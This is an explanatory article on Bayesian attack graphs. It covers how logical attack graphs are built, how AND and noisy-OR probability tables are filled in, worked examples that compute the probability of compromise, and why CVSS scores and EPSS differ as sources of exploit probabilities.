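# Bayesian attack graphs for computing the probability of network compromise

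## What is an attack graph, and what does a Bayesian network add to it?

An attack graph is a directed graph (a set of points with arrows between them) that shows which privileges and conditions an attacker needs for each step of a network intrusion, and what each step yields. A Bayesian attack graph adds conditional probabilities, so that an analyst can solve it as a Bayesian network and calculate the probability that an intruder reaches a given machine. Security staff use attack graphs to decide which weaknesses to repair first. The Bayesian version also helps them judge, after an alarm, how far an intruder has probably got. Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, dates the first models of this family to the 1990s and compares 70 named varieties. Notation has never been standardized, and a node may represent different things in different papers.

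### A small office network

A hypothetical office has four machines. A web server accepts connections from the internet. A staff computer accepts no connections from outside, but its user opens web pages and attachments. A file server accepts connections only from the web server and the staff computer, and an accounts database accepts connections only from the file server.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is an attack step that uses a vulnerability or a misconfiguration to gain a new privilege, meaning a level of access on a machine, account or service. Suppose the web server runs a program with a flaw that lets a stranger execute commands. The preconditions of the exploit are that the program is running and that the attacker can send it traffic. The postcondition is that the attacker can run commands on the web server. From there the attacker can now reach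 the file server and attack a flaw in its file-sharing service. The attacker can also get in through the staff computer, by using a malicious image to take control of it and then finding a file server password that an administrator left on its disk. One more exploit takes the attacker from the file server to the database. Security staff call this progress from machine to machine inside a network "lateral movement".

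A scanner that checks the four machines separately produces a list of flaws, perhaps each with a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, object that such scores treat each vulnerability in isolation, and that counting vulnerabilities does not measure the security of the whole network. In their example, a workstation user attacks a database server, and the attack graph contains three paths. One begins with a flaw in the file server's secure shell service, another with a flaw in its file transfer service, and the shortest goes straight to the database server. All three end with the same local exploit on the database server. Repairing the flaw it uses closes every path, while blocking secure shell traffic at the firewall closes only one, and a list of scores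 would not show this difference.

A list can also make flaws look more urgent than they are. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a test of the analysis tool of the same name on part of a real network with about seven hundred users. The shared workstations had four known vulnerabilities. Three were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and were useful only to someone who already had access to the machine. Only trusted people had that access. Outsiders could exploit the fourth, in an image-handling library, and it alone exposed the users' files. The administrators could therefore patch the library and leave the kernel alone, which avoided rebooting machines that had been running for months. If outsiders had later found another way into the workstations, the kernel flaws would have become useful to attackers again.

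### State-based and logical graphs

Early tools drew one node for each state of the whole network. Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprinted a 2002 paper by Sheyner and colleagues that defines an attack graph as a set of states, a relation that specifies which state can follow which, a set of initial states, and a set of success states in which the intruder has reached the goal. Each state records every machine's services, flaws and connections and the attacker's level of access on it, and each arrow is a single exploit. Sheyner and colleagues wrote a safety property, such as "the intruder never gains full control of host 2", and gave it and a model of the network to a model checker, a program that searches the reachable states for violations. A standard model checker stops at one counterexample, but Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs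 to keep every state from which the intruder could still succeed.

The drawback of a state-based graph is its size. In the invented office, the attacker can hold ten combinations of the four privileges, so the graph has ten nodes. Adding ten more machines, each open to its own exploit, multiplies the number of combinations by 2^10, to 10,240. The graph also contains many paths that differ only in the order of unrelated steps. Sheyner and colleagues' first example, with two target hosts, took about five seconds. When they added two hosts and four kinds of attack, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours, though most of that time went on an inefficient graph-building routine and only five minutes on model checking. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried the same tool on ten hosts with five vulnerabilities each and got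 a graph of 10 million edges.

A logical attack graph has separate nodes for individual conditions and exploits. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, write it as

G = (E ∪ C, R_r ∪ R_i),

where E is the set of exploits, C the set of security conditions, R_r the "require" arrows from conditions to exploits, and R_i the "imply" arrows from exploits to conditions. The office needs four privilege nodes, five exploit nodes and a handful of nodes for facts such as "the web server runs the flawed program". Ten more machines add ten privileges and ten exploits with their facts, and nothing multiplies. Most exploits involve an attacking machine and a victim, so their number grows roughly with the square of the number of machines, which is polynomial growth. For Sheyner and colleagues' enlarged example, Ammann,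 Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, calculated in 2002 that at most 229 nodes would do. In the words of Ou and colleagues, a state-based graph illustrates "how the attack can happen" and a logical one "why the attack can happen".

### Monotonicity

The saving depends on the assumption that the attacker never loses a privilege, which is called monotonicity. In Ammann and colleagues' formulation, a precondition that becomes true stays true, and no exploit may require a condition to be false. The attacker therefore never has to backtrack, and the order of steps doesn't matter. A program can start from the initial conditions, apply every exploit whose preconditions hold, add the resulting conditions, and repeat until nothing new appears. With |A| conditions and |E| exploits, this takes at most on the order of |A|² × |E| operations.

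Real attacks break the assumption in several ways. Port forwarding, in which the attacker relays traffic through an intermediate machine, uses up a network port that another attack might need. Some intruders patch the vulnerability they used to get in. An attacker may also be caught and removed, a case that Ammann and colleagues left out. They considered the first two harmless, because a clever attacker can switch one port back and forth between two attacks, and a patch that shuts out rivals does not hinder the intruder who installed it. Their laboratory had spent over a year encoding exploits from penetration-testing courses without finding a worse exception, though they called this "hardly a guarantee".

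A monotonic graph assumes the attacker keeps everything gained, so it may include attacks that would fail in practice, but the assumption does not cause it to miss any. That suits an engineer who wants to prove a database unreachable better than one who wants an accurate probability. Podder, Caglar and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, raise a different objection, that an attacker who moves laterally may return to a machine visited earlier, which a monotonic model does not represent. They let attacks switch conditions off as well as on. Deciding whether any attack path exists then becomes PSPACE-complete, and no known method for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

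### How a tool derives the graph

The attack graph of a large network is hard to draw by hand, so MulVAL, a tool many later researchers have used, generates it automatically. A scanner on each machine reports which vulnerable programs are present, which ports they listen on and what privileges they run with. A vulnerability database supplies the effect of each flaw. A reachability table, taken from the firewalls and routers, lists which machines each machine may contact and on which ports. MulVAL turns this information into facts in Datalog, a simple logic-programming language, and derives the graph by applying general rules (24 in the 2005 version). One rule is, in effect, that an attacker can run code on a host with a program's privileges if the program has a remotely exploitable flaw that yields those privileges and the attacker can send packets to the port it listens on. Another is that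 an attacker who can run code on one host can contact whatever that host may contact.

Ou and colleagues describe a simulated attack that chains these rules together. The internet can reach the web server, which runs flawed software, so the attacker gains control of it. The web server can reach a flawed service on the file server, so the attacker gains control of that too. The workstations load their programs from the file server, so the attacker can replace a program there and wait for a user to run it. Reasoning over 2,000 hosts took 15.8 seconds, but the early tool printed attack paths one at a time, and on a real network of 20 machines the number of paths became enormous. Ou, Boyer and McQueen published a new version a year later. It records each application of a rule once and links the records into a single graph, so an ordinary computer could handle fully connected networks of 1,000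 machines.

An attack graph is only as complete as the facts and rules used to build it. In 2005, MulVAL's rules covered 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in the catalogue it used and could not handle flaws that only leak information. Any path that the facts and rules don't describe is missing from the graph, and adding probabilities later does not restore it.

Researchers continue to develop both approaches to generating attack graphs. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, kept the detailed state-based form and split the work across a computing cluster. For 150 computers, a fifth of them vulnerable, their program produced 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges in a little over two minutes on two cluster nodes. Merging the partial graphs took about half of that time. Adding more nodes made the whole run slower, so their benefit is mainly extra memory, and the graph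 still grows exponentially. Podder and colleagues translate network configurations and vulnerability descriptions into a planning problem, in which each exploit is an action and an attack path is a plan, and give it to general-purpose planning software. An administrator can then change the network in the model and see whether an attack path still exists.

### Adding probabilities

The graphs described so far show only whether an attacker can reach a target. On a sizeable network the attacker very often can, so the result does not help an administrator choose between two repairs. Researchers have wanted probabilities since the early days of attack graphs. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* was already looking for attack paths with a high probability of success. Sheyner and colleagues later treated their state graph as a decision problem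 for the intruder and computed the probability that an intruder who always chose the best next step would succeed unnoticed. Using detection rates that they admitted were arbitrary, they got 0.2, which fell to 0.025 when they added a sensor between the two target hosts. However, the calculation uses the state-based graph, so it grows with the size of that graph.

A Bayesian network can be built on the much smaller logical graph. Dantu and colleagues (2004) and Liu and Man (2005) proposed early versions of this, followed by Frigault and Wang (2008). Singhal and Ou credit Frigault and colleagues with the idea of converting an attack graph and the scores of its individual vulnerabilities into a Bayesian network that yields a cumulative probability. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) extended the approach to managing risk, including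 choosing countermeasures.

A Bayesian network consists of random variables, which are quantities whose values are uncertain, and arrows between them. In an attack graph, each variable is true if the attacker holds a certain privilege and false if not. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Each variable has a conditional probability table that lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The arrows may not form a directed cycle, and monotonicity alone does not rule such cycles out.

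Write W, S, F and D for control of the web server, the staff computer, the file server and the database in the invented office. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Let the attacker gain W with probability 0.5 and S, independently, with probability 0.2. The file server has two parents, and its table is this:

| Attacker controls web server (W) | Attacker controls staff computer (S) | Probability of gaining file server (F) |
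|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.4 |
| no | yes | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 0.7 |

The last row assumes that the two exploits fail independently, so both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The database has one parent, the file server, and its probability of compromise is 0.5 if the attacker controls that server and 0 otherwise.

The joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values of all the variables. In a Bayesian network it is the product of one factor per node, each taken from that node's table:

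P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

For the office, this is P(W, S, F, D) = P(W) × P(S) × P(F | W, S) × P(D | F). The chance that the attacker takes the web server, the file server and the database but not the staff computer is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08. Four variables have 16 combinations and forty have about a trillion, so nobody could fill in a full table for a real network, whereas the small tables need only local judgements. The factorisation assumes that once we know whether the attacker controls the file server, the route there doesn't affect the chance of taking the database. This assumption would fail if the attacker's skill affected every step.

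The prior marginal probability of a node is its probability before any evidence is observed, summed over all possible states of the other nodes. The attacker can reach the file server having compromised only the web server (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16), only the staff computer (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05), or both (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.07). The total is 0.28, and the probability for the database is half of that, 0.14. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this calculation static analysis when the network is not under attack, and dynamic analysis when it is repeated during an attack.

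Suppose investigators establish that the attacker controls the file server. A node's posterior probability is its probability given such evidence. For the database, it rises from 0.14 to 0.5. The evidence also changes probabilities against the direction of the arrows. The cases in which the attacker controls both the web server and the file server have a total probability of 0.16 + 0.07 = 0.23, out of 0.28 for the file server overall. The posterior probability of W is therefore 0.23 / 0.28, about 0.82, up from 0.5. For the staff computer it is 0.12 / 0.28, about 0.43, up from 0.2, so the web server is the better place to look first. If the investigators instead check the staff computer first and find the attacker there, that likely explains the break-in at the file server, and the probability for the web server falls from 0.82 to 0.07 / 0.12, about 0.58.

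## How is an attack graph turned into a Bayesian network?

An analyst turns an attack graph into a Bayesian network by treating every node as a true-or-false variable, deciding whether it needs all of its parents or only one, and filling in its conditional probability table from the success probabilities of the individual exploits. Poolsappasit and colleagues formally defined the resulting network, and Muñoz-González and colleagues later adopted that definition's rules for filling in the tables.

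### The formal definition

Poolsappasit and colleagues call each variable an attribute. An attribute may stand for a vulnerability, an insecure setting on a machine, an insecure feature of the network such as a lax firewall rule, or a privilege the attacker holds. An attribute S is true with probability P(S) and false with probability 1 − P(S).

An atomic attack is a single step from one attribute, the precondition, to a different one, the postcondition. It uses an exploit e, which succeeds with probability P(e) > 0 when the precondition is true. The definition also requires that no chain of other attributes leads from the precondition to the postcondition, so that analysts record such a chain as several attacks instead of one. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, because it excludes a direct attack whenever a longer route also exists. In Muñoz-González and colleagues' example,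 an attacker can gain user access to a server either with one exploit or by a longer route from the same starting point. The sensible reading is that each arrow should represent one exploit.

A Bayesian attack graph is then the tuple

BAG = (S, τ, ε, 𝒫).

Here S is the set of attributes. External attributes are the attacker's starting points, which no attack in the graph produces. Terminal attributes lead to no further attack, and internal attributes lie in between. τ is the set of arrows. ε labels each internal or terminal attribute as AND or OR, and 𝒫 contains a conditional probability table for each of these attributes. The administrator assigns probabilities to the external attributes directly. Poolsappasit and colleagues used their own tool to produce a graph with 20 attack scenarios for a test network of eight hosts with 13 listed vulnerabilities.

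The AND and OR labels give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a node to be true. An AND node can be true only if all of its parents are true, but it can still be false when they are, because an exploit can fail even when the attacker has everything it requires. In an ordinary attack graph, by contrast, an attacker who meets the preconditions always succeeds.

### Tables for AND nodes and OR nodes

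Suppose a node X has n parents, and the exploit on the arrow from parent i succeeds with probability pᵢ. Poolsappasit and colleagues derive these probabilities from CVSS scores. For an AND node,

P(X | parents) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ if every parent is true, and 0 otherwise.

If an attacker needs two separate exploits to take over a machine, with illustrative success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the probability table for the takeover node has 0.1 in the row where both parents are true and 0 in the other three rows.

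The AND rule multiplies the probabilities on the arrows, so an exploit with several preconditions can have its chance of failure counted more than once. The attack on the office web server is a single exploit with two preconditions, a running program and a way to send it traffic. If the exploit succeeds with probability 0.8 and the analyst writes 0.8 on both arrows, the rule gives 0.64. The analyst should instead write 0.8 on one arrow and 1 on the other.

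For an OR node, the rule is

P(X | parents) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ), multiplied over the true parents only,

where ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. If no parent is true, the probability is 0. This is the noisy-OR rule, under which the attacker fails to gain the node only if every available exploit independently fails. It is "noisy" because a true parent may fail to make the node true, which cannot happen with an ordinary logical OR. The file server's table in the office example followed this rule.

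A node with ten parents has a table of 2^10 = 1,024 rows, but noisy-OR fills it in from only ten numbers. For each parent, an expert estimates how likely the node is to be true when that parent alone is true. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026), which applies Bayesian networks to smaller businesses, uses the rule because asking people for every row of a large table is impractical and error-prone. Its model also includes a leak probability, the chance that the node is true through some cause the graph does not list. The OR rule above sets the leak to zero, although Poolsappasit and colleagues allow an administrator to replace the zeros in the tables with small positive numbers to cover unknown flaws.

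### A worked example with four nodes

Poolsappasit and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an attack on a file transfer server. Node D represents a remote attacker. Node B is true if the attacker has exploited a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets an attacker write more data into memory than the program has set aside) in the file transfer program, and node C is true if the attacker has exploited one in the server's secure shell service. Node A represents full control of the server. Arrows run from D to B and C, and from B and C to A.

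The administrator believes that a remote attack will occur with probability 0.7, so P(D) = 0.7. If D is true, B is true with probability 0.85 and C with probability 0.70. If D is false, so are B and C. Node A is an OR node, and the exploits leading to it from B and C have probabilities of 0.65 and 1. The noisy-OR rule gives A this table:

| B | C | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0 |
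| true | false | 0.65 |
| false | true | 1 |
| true | true | 1 − (0.35 × 0) = 1 |

The prior marginal probability of B is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and that of C is 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49. To find the probability of A, we list every combination of D, B and C that can occur, calculate its probability, and multiply by the matching entry in A's table:

| D | B | C | Probability of this combination | Probability of A, given B and C | Product |
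|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.4165 | 1 | 0.4165 |
| true | true | false | 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.1785 | 0.65 | 0.1160 |
| true | false | true | 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.0735 | 1 | 0.0735 |
| true | false | false | 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.0315 | 0 | 0 |
| false | false | false | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.606, the same total that Poolsappasit (2010) gets from the same three non-zero terms in *Towards an Efficient Vulnerability Analysis Methodology for Better Security Risk Management*. The sum has to cover combinations of B and C because both depend on D. Treating their marginal probabilities as independent would overstate the result.

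The word "prior" can cause confusion here. Poolsappasit and colleagues call the 0.7 that the administrator assigns to D a prior probability and 0.606 the unconditional probability of A, but when they discuss evidence of an attack, they also call figures such as 0.606 "prior unconditional" probabilities. Both numbers are marginal probabilities, and both are prior in the sense that they describe the network before any evidence arrives.

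### Two forms of the graph

The four-node graph has no separate nodes for exploits. Muñoz-González and colleagues derive this form from the logical attack graph, which has nodes for both exploits and conditions. They treat each exploit's success probability as a fixed number rather than as a random variable, so each exploit becomes part of an arrow and only the conditions remain as nodes. Other models keep the exploits as nodes in two main ways.

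*Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) describes a plain Bayesian attack graph as bipartite, meaning that its nodes form two sets, exploits and conditions, and every arrow runs from one set to the other. An exploit needs all the conditions that point to it (AND), and a condition needs only one of the exploits that point to it (OR). Each node v also has its own local probability p(v). *BSAGIoT* (2025), a model of security in networks of connected devices, still starts from a bipartite graph and uses the same AND and OR rules.

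The other form comes from the logical graphs that MulVAL generates, and has three kinds of node:

- Leaf nodes have no parents. They represent facts about the network, such as a running program, a permitted connection or a known flaw.
- AND nodes represent actions, such as exploiting a flaw or moving to another machine.
- OR nodes represent what the attacker has achieved, such as the ability to run commands on a particular host.

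A leaf is true with its local probability p(v). An AND node is true with probability p(v) if all its parents are true, and an OR node is true with probability p(v) if at least one parent is true. Otherwise the node is false. An OR node therefore has a single probability, whereas the noisy-OR rule has one for each arrow. The two agree when each exploit is an AND node and the OR node's probability is 1. In the worked example, A would have two AND nodes as parents, one with probability 0.65 that requires B and another with probability 1 that requires C. If both B and C are true, the two exploits fail independently and A is true if either succeeds, just as under the noisy-OR rule.

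Matthews and colleagues prove that any plain graph can become a graph of leaves, AND nodes and OR nodes. The proof is a set of instructions for relabelling:

1. Make every condition that no exploit produces a leaf.
2. Make every other condition an OR node.
3. Make every exploit an AND node.
4. Keep all the arrows and local probabilities.

The relabelling does not change any results, because an exploit already needed all its conditions and a condition already needed only one exploit. In the worked example, D becomes a leaf; A, B and C become OR nodes; and the four exploits become AND nodes.

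Matthews and colleagues regard the MulVAL form as more general because its nodes do not have to alternate between two sets, so one AND node may lead straight to another. The difference in generality is slight, because an analyst can always restore the alternation by inserting a dummy node with probability 1, but the MulVAL form carries more detail about the network. When Matthews and colleagues generated artificial graphs to resemble typical ones, they made half of the nodes leaves, 35% AND nodes and 15% OR nodes.

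### Moving the randomness into the leaves

In both forms, any node can involve randomness. Matthews and colleagues show that all the randomness can be moved to the leaves. They give each node v an extra parent v′, which has no parents of its own and is true with probability p(v). The values of the original node's parents then fully determine its value, so the graph works like an electronic logic circuit with random inputs. An AND node is true if v′ and all its original parents are true, and an OR node is true if v′ and at least one of its original parents are true.

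For the worked example, imagine tossing a weighted coin for the attacker and one for each exploit before anything happens. The attacker's coin comes up "yes" with probability 0.7, and the coins for the exploits from D to B, D to C, B to A and C to A do so with probabilities of 0.85, 0.70, 0.65 and 1. Once the coins have landed, nothing is left to chance. The attacker gains A if the attacker's coin says yes and at least one of the two routes has only yes coins. The route through B works with probability 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.5525 and the route through C with probability 0.70, so

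P(A) = 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.5525) × (1 − 0.70)] = 0.606.

After each set of tosses, an analyst could remove the exploits whose tosses failed and search the rest as an ordinary attack graph. Matthews and colleagues prove that this search reaches a single answer after finitely many steps, because nodes can change from false to true but never back. The probability of a node is therefore the total probability of the sets of tosses that leave it reachable.

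The result also depends on whether the model treats attacks as independent. Suppose an attacker can attack one flaw in a file server from either of two machines, with a success probability of 0.4 (an illustrative number). If each attack is an AND node that succeeds independently with that probability, an attacker who controls both machines succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the probability belongs to a single leaf that represents the flaw, both attacks work or neither does, and the result is 0.4. Matthews and colleagues put the probabilities on the leaves in their calculations and set the others to 1. A model with probabilities on the arrows gives 0.64. The 0.4 result is more realistic if the exploit's success depends on how the server is set up, and 0.64 is more realistic if it depends on chance at each attempt.

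### What the output probability means

Singhal and Ou, quoted in Route Fifty's *New technique maps attack paths to quantify cyber risk* (2011), distinguish between two kinds of metric. A component metric, such as the 0.65 on the arrow from B to A, is the chance that one attack step succeeds when all its preconditions are met. A cumulative metric, such as the 0.606 for A, combines the component metrics over the whole graph.

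The output is the probability that the attacker can reach the goal by trying every available exploit once, with independent outcomes. Matthews and colleagues suggest imagining the probabilities as populations of attackers and counting each attacker only once at a node. In the worked example, 7,000 of 10,000 possible attackers attack, and about 6,060 of them gain control of the server. The resulting probability of 0.606 therefore includes the administrator's guess of 0.7 for the chance that anyone attacks. If an attack is certain, the probability is 0.606 / 0.7, or about 0.866. Muñoz-González and colleagues prefer to make this assumption, and set the starting node to 1.

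The calculation ignores the fact that real attackers choose between exploits. An attacker who is certain to attack succeeds with probability 0.5525 using only the route through B, 0.70 using only the route through C, and 0.866 if willing to try both. Extra attempts never hurt the attacker in this model, so the output is an upper limit for attackers who try fewer exploits, if the component probabilities are right. Matthews and colleagues describe the value of an AND node as the probability that an attacker "will travel along that specific route", but this is true only if the attacker takes every open route. An analyst could try to include choice by defining each exploit's probability as the chance that the attacker both picks it and succeeds. The noisy-OR rule would then treat the choices as independent, although an attacker who picks one route is often less likely to try another.

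The independence assumption also leaves out differences between attackers. Muñoz-González and colleagues state that, in their model, all attackers have the same skills and preferences, and success against one machine does not change the chance of success against a similar one. In practice, an expert may succeed with several exploits that a beginner could not use.

The model also leaves out detection. Nobody notices the attacker, removes them or repairs a flaw partway through the attack. Suppose that defenders have an illustrative 10% chance of stopping the attacker during each exploit. The route through C has two exploits, so its chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.70 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567. Each additional attempt now risks being stopped, so trying everything may no longer be the attacker's best plan. Sheyner and colleagues' calculation on a state-based graph included both choice and detection,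 but it required a much larger graph. Homer et al., in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks*, note that the state graph of a Markov model, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, can also quickly become too large to build, depending on what the model assumes about the attacker's behaviour.

The last thing the model omits is repeated attempts. Each coin is flipped only once, so an attacker whose exploit fails cannot try again. This is reasonable if the exploit failed because the server runs a version of the program without the flaw, since a second attempt would also fail, but less reasonable if the exploit depends on timing. If attempts are independent, an exploit with a success probability of 0.4 works at least once in two attempts with probability 0.64. In the worked example, an attacker who could retry every exploit indefinitely would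 eventually gain A, so the probability of A would rise from 0.606 to 0.7, the probability that there is an attacker.

For the same reason, 0.606 has no time period, so it is not the risk per month or per year. A model needs explicit time steps to give such a figure. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026) uses a Bayesian attack graph with time steps for a group of agents that track targets together. The probability that an attacker has compromised an agent depends on which agents were compromised one step earlier. Monitoring provides evidence at each step. It misses some compromised agents but never flags an uncompromised one.

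## Where do the exploit probabilities come from?

Analysts usually derive the probabilities on the graph's arrows from public scores for individual vulnerabilities. The US National Vulnerability Database lists publicly known flaws by CVE number and holds a CVSS score for most of them, so a tool can look up a score for almost every flaw that a scanner finds. However, CVSS rates how serious a flaw is, while a Bayesian attack graph needs the probability that an attacker who tries to exploit the flaw on a particular machine will succeed. Researchers have proposed several rules for converting the score into this probability, and these rules can give probabilities for the same flaw that differ by a factor of nearly four.

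### The metrics that describe difficulty

A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines two subscores. The impact subscore describes the damage a successful attack would do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The exploitability subscore describes how hard the attack is. In version 2, the subject of Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, in *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, exploitability depends on three metrics, each with a fixed weight for each level:

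- Access vector is where the attacker has to be: on the machine itself (0.395), on an adjacent network (0.646), or anywhere that can reach the machine over a network (1.0).
- Access complexity is how special the conditions for the attack are: high (0.35), medium (0.61) or low (0.71).
- Authentication is how many times the attacker has to log in first: more than once (0.45), once (0.56) or not at all (0.704).

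The subscore is 20 × access vector × access complexity × authentication. For the kind of flaw that is easiest to exploit, this is 20 × 1.0 × 0.71 × 0.704 = 9.997, which rounds to 10.

Poolsappasit and colleagues leave out the impact subscore, because they want to estimate likelihood, and define the success probability of an exploit e as

P(e) = 2 × access vector × access complexity × authentication.

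The exploit probability is the CVSS version 2 exploitability subscore divided by ten. It ranges from 0.12, for a flaw that requires access to the machine itself, special conditions and several logins, to 0.9997, for the flaws that are easiest to exploit. A flaw that can be reached only from an adjacent network, but has low complexity and needs no login, gets 0.65, the figure on the arrow from B to A in the four-node example.

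Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, also divide the exploitability subscore by ten, but they lower a result of 1.0 to 0.95 because a probability of 1 would mean that the attacker had already reached the next privilege without exploiting anything. With these inputs, they calculate a 79.9% chance that an attacker from the internet compromises the database server of a small example company.

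Other researchers base the probability only on complexity. Matthews and colleagues use the CVSS version 2 weights directly as probabilities: 0.71 for low complexity, 0.61 for medium or unknown, and 0.35 for high. They apply the same values to flaws scored under version 3, although that version has only two complexity levels, with different weights. They call the method a useful approximation but "very abstract". Singhal and Ou use 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for low, medium and high complexity, and do not derive these numbers from data.

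One of Singhal and Ou's examples is a flaw in the Apache web server, numbered CVE-2006-3747. An attacker can send the server a specially written web address that crashes it and may let the attacker run commands. The flaw has high complexity, an exploitability subscore of 4.9 and a base score of 7.6. The rules give it these probabilities:

| Rule | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Singhal and Ou's value for high complexity | 0.20 |
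| Matthews and colleagues' value for high complexity | 0.35 |
| Version 2 exploitability subscore divided by ten | 0.49 |
| Base score divided by ten | 0.76 |

The last rule is the hardest to defend, because the base score includes impact. For example, only a local user can exploit an overflow flaw in the NOD32 antivirus program, and only after another user scans a folder with an excessively long path. The flaw's exploitability subscore is 1.9, but its base score is 6.2 because a successful attacker would gain all of the other user's privileges. Dividing the base score by ten therefore gives this difficult attack a probability of 0.62.

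The relative differences grow when the attacker needs several steps. In Singhal and Ou's example, the attacker exploits the Apache flaw and then a flaw in the database server. The second flaw has medium complexity and a base score of 8.5. Their values give the two-step attack a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Dividing the base scores by ten would give 0.76 × 0.85, or about 0.65.

Using the access vector in an attack graph can also count the same obstacle twice. Suppose an attacker has a user account on a machine and wants full control of it through a local flaw with low complexity that requires no further login. Poolsappasit and colleagues' formula gives 2 × 0.395 × 0.71 × 0.704, or about 0.39, whereas the same flaw would get almost 1 if the attacker could exploit it over the network. The local flaw gets a lower probability because an attacker must first get onto the machine, but the graph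 already has a node for that step, and the exploit's probability applies only after it. The formula can double-count authentication too if the graph has a separate node for holding a password. Rules that use only complexity avoid this error, though their probabilities may still be inaccurate.

### Why a severity score is not a probability

If an analyst gives many attacks a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them should succeed. Forecasters call probabilities that pass this test calibrated. The designers of CVSS were not aiming for calibration. Singhal and Ou explain that its equations weight the metrics according to security experts' assessments, so that organisations can compare flaws and decide which to address first. The version 2 formula multiplies by 20 to stretch the result to a scale that ends at 10, which is why the easiest flaws receive a probability close to 1 under Poolsappasit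 and colleagues' rule.

Version 3 shows how arbitrary the result is. It replaced authentication with the privileges that the attacker requires, and made the need for a user's cooperation, such as opening a file, a metric of its own. In version 3.1, as the *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator* sets out, the exploitability subscore is

8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.

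In CVSS version 3, the highest weights are 0.85 for an attack over the network, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges and 0.85 for no user interaction. Their product, multiplied by 8.22, is 3.89. Dividing by ten gives a probability of at most 0.39, even for a flaw that would have received almost 1 under version 2. The lower value reflects a change in the formula rather than new evidence about how often the attack works.

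The drop comes from a change in how the base score is calculated. Version 2 calculated both subscores on a scale up to 10 and then gave exploitability a weight of 0.4. As NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* show, version 3.1 adds the two subscores, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the attack affects components beyond the vulnerable one, and caps the total at 10. The exploitability subscore therefore already reflects its smaller share. An analyst could divide by 3.89 instead of 10 and get a maximum of 1 again, with equally little evidence. Muñoz-González and colleagues cite version 3, but their adjustment from 1.0 to 0.95 makes sense only with version 2 scores, because a version 3 subscore can never reach 10.

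FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, has tried to discourage misuse of its scores. Version 3.1, published in June 2019, added no metrics or values. According to *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, a review by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, its main purpose was to clarify the standard, including that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2016 that CVSS scores do not estimate the chance of exploitation. They preferred the exploitability subscore because it is at least meant to measure difficulty.

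Version 4.0, released in November 2023, adds a metric for attack requirements, meaning conditions on the target that the attacker cannot control, such as a particular configuration. It also drops the multiplication formula. FIRST had experts rank groups of metric combinations by severity. A program looks up a flaw's group and adjusts the score within it. Version 4.0 has no exploitability subscore, so an analyst cannot apply Poolsappasit and colleagues' formula or divide the subscore by ten.

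Dividing the whole version 4.0 score by ten would be no better. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that if the user supplies no information about threats or the local environment, the calculation defaults to the highest severity, which for threats means assuming that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the vendor's base score as covering a reasonable worst case in an environment without mitigations. These worst-case assumptions make the score a sensible starting point for a company deciding what to patch, but a poor estimate of what will happen in a network with defences.

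### EPSS: a forecast of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will try to exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws and criticised CVSS in 2018, describes EPSS as a data-driven model.

The developers collect a description of each vulnerability and records of exploitation activity from security companies' sensors. The description includes the vulnerability's age, the vendor, the type of flaw, its CVSS metrics, and whether anyone has published exploit code or added the flaw to an attack tool. To train the model, the developers pair descriptions from a past date with the attacks the sensors detected over the following 30 days. The model learns which features tend to precede attacks, and it recalculates the score of every listed vulnerability daily.

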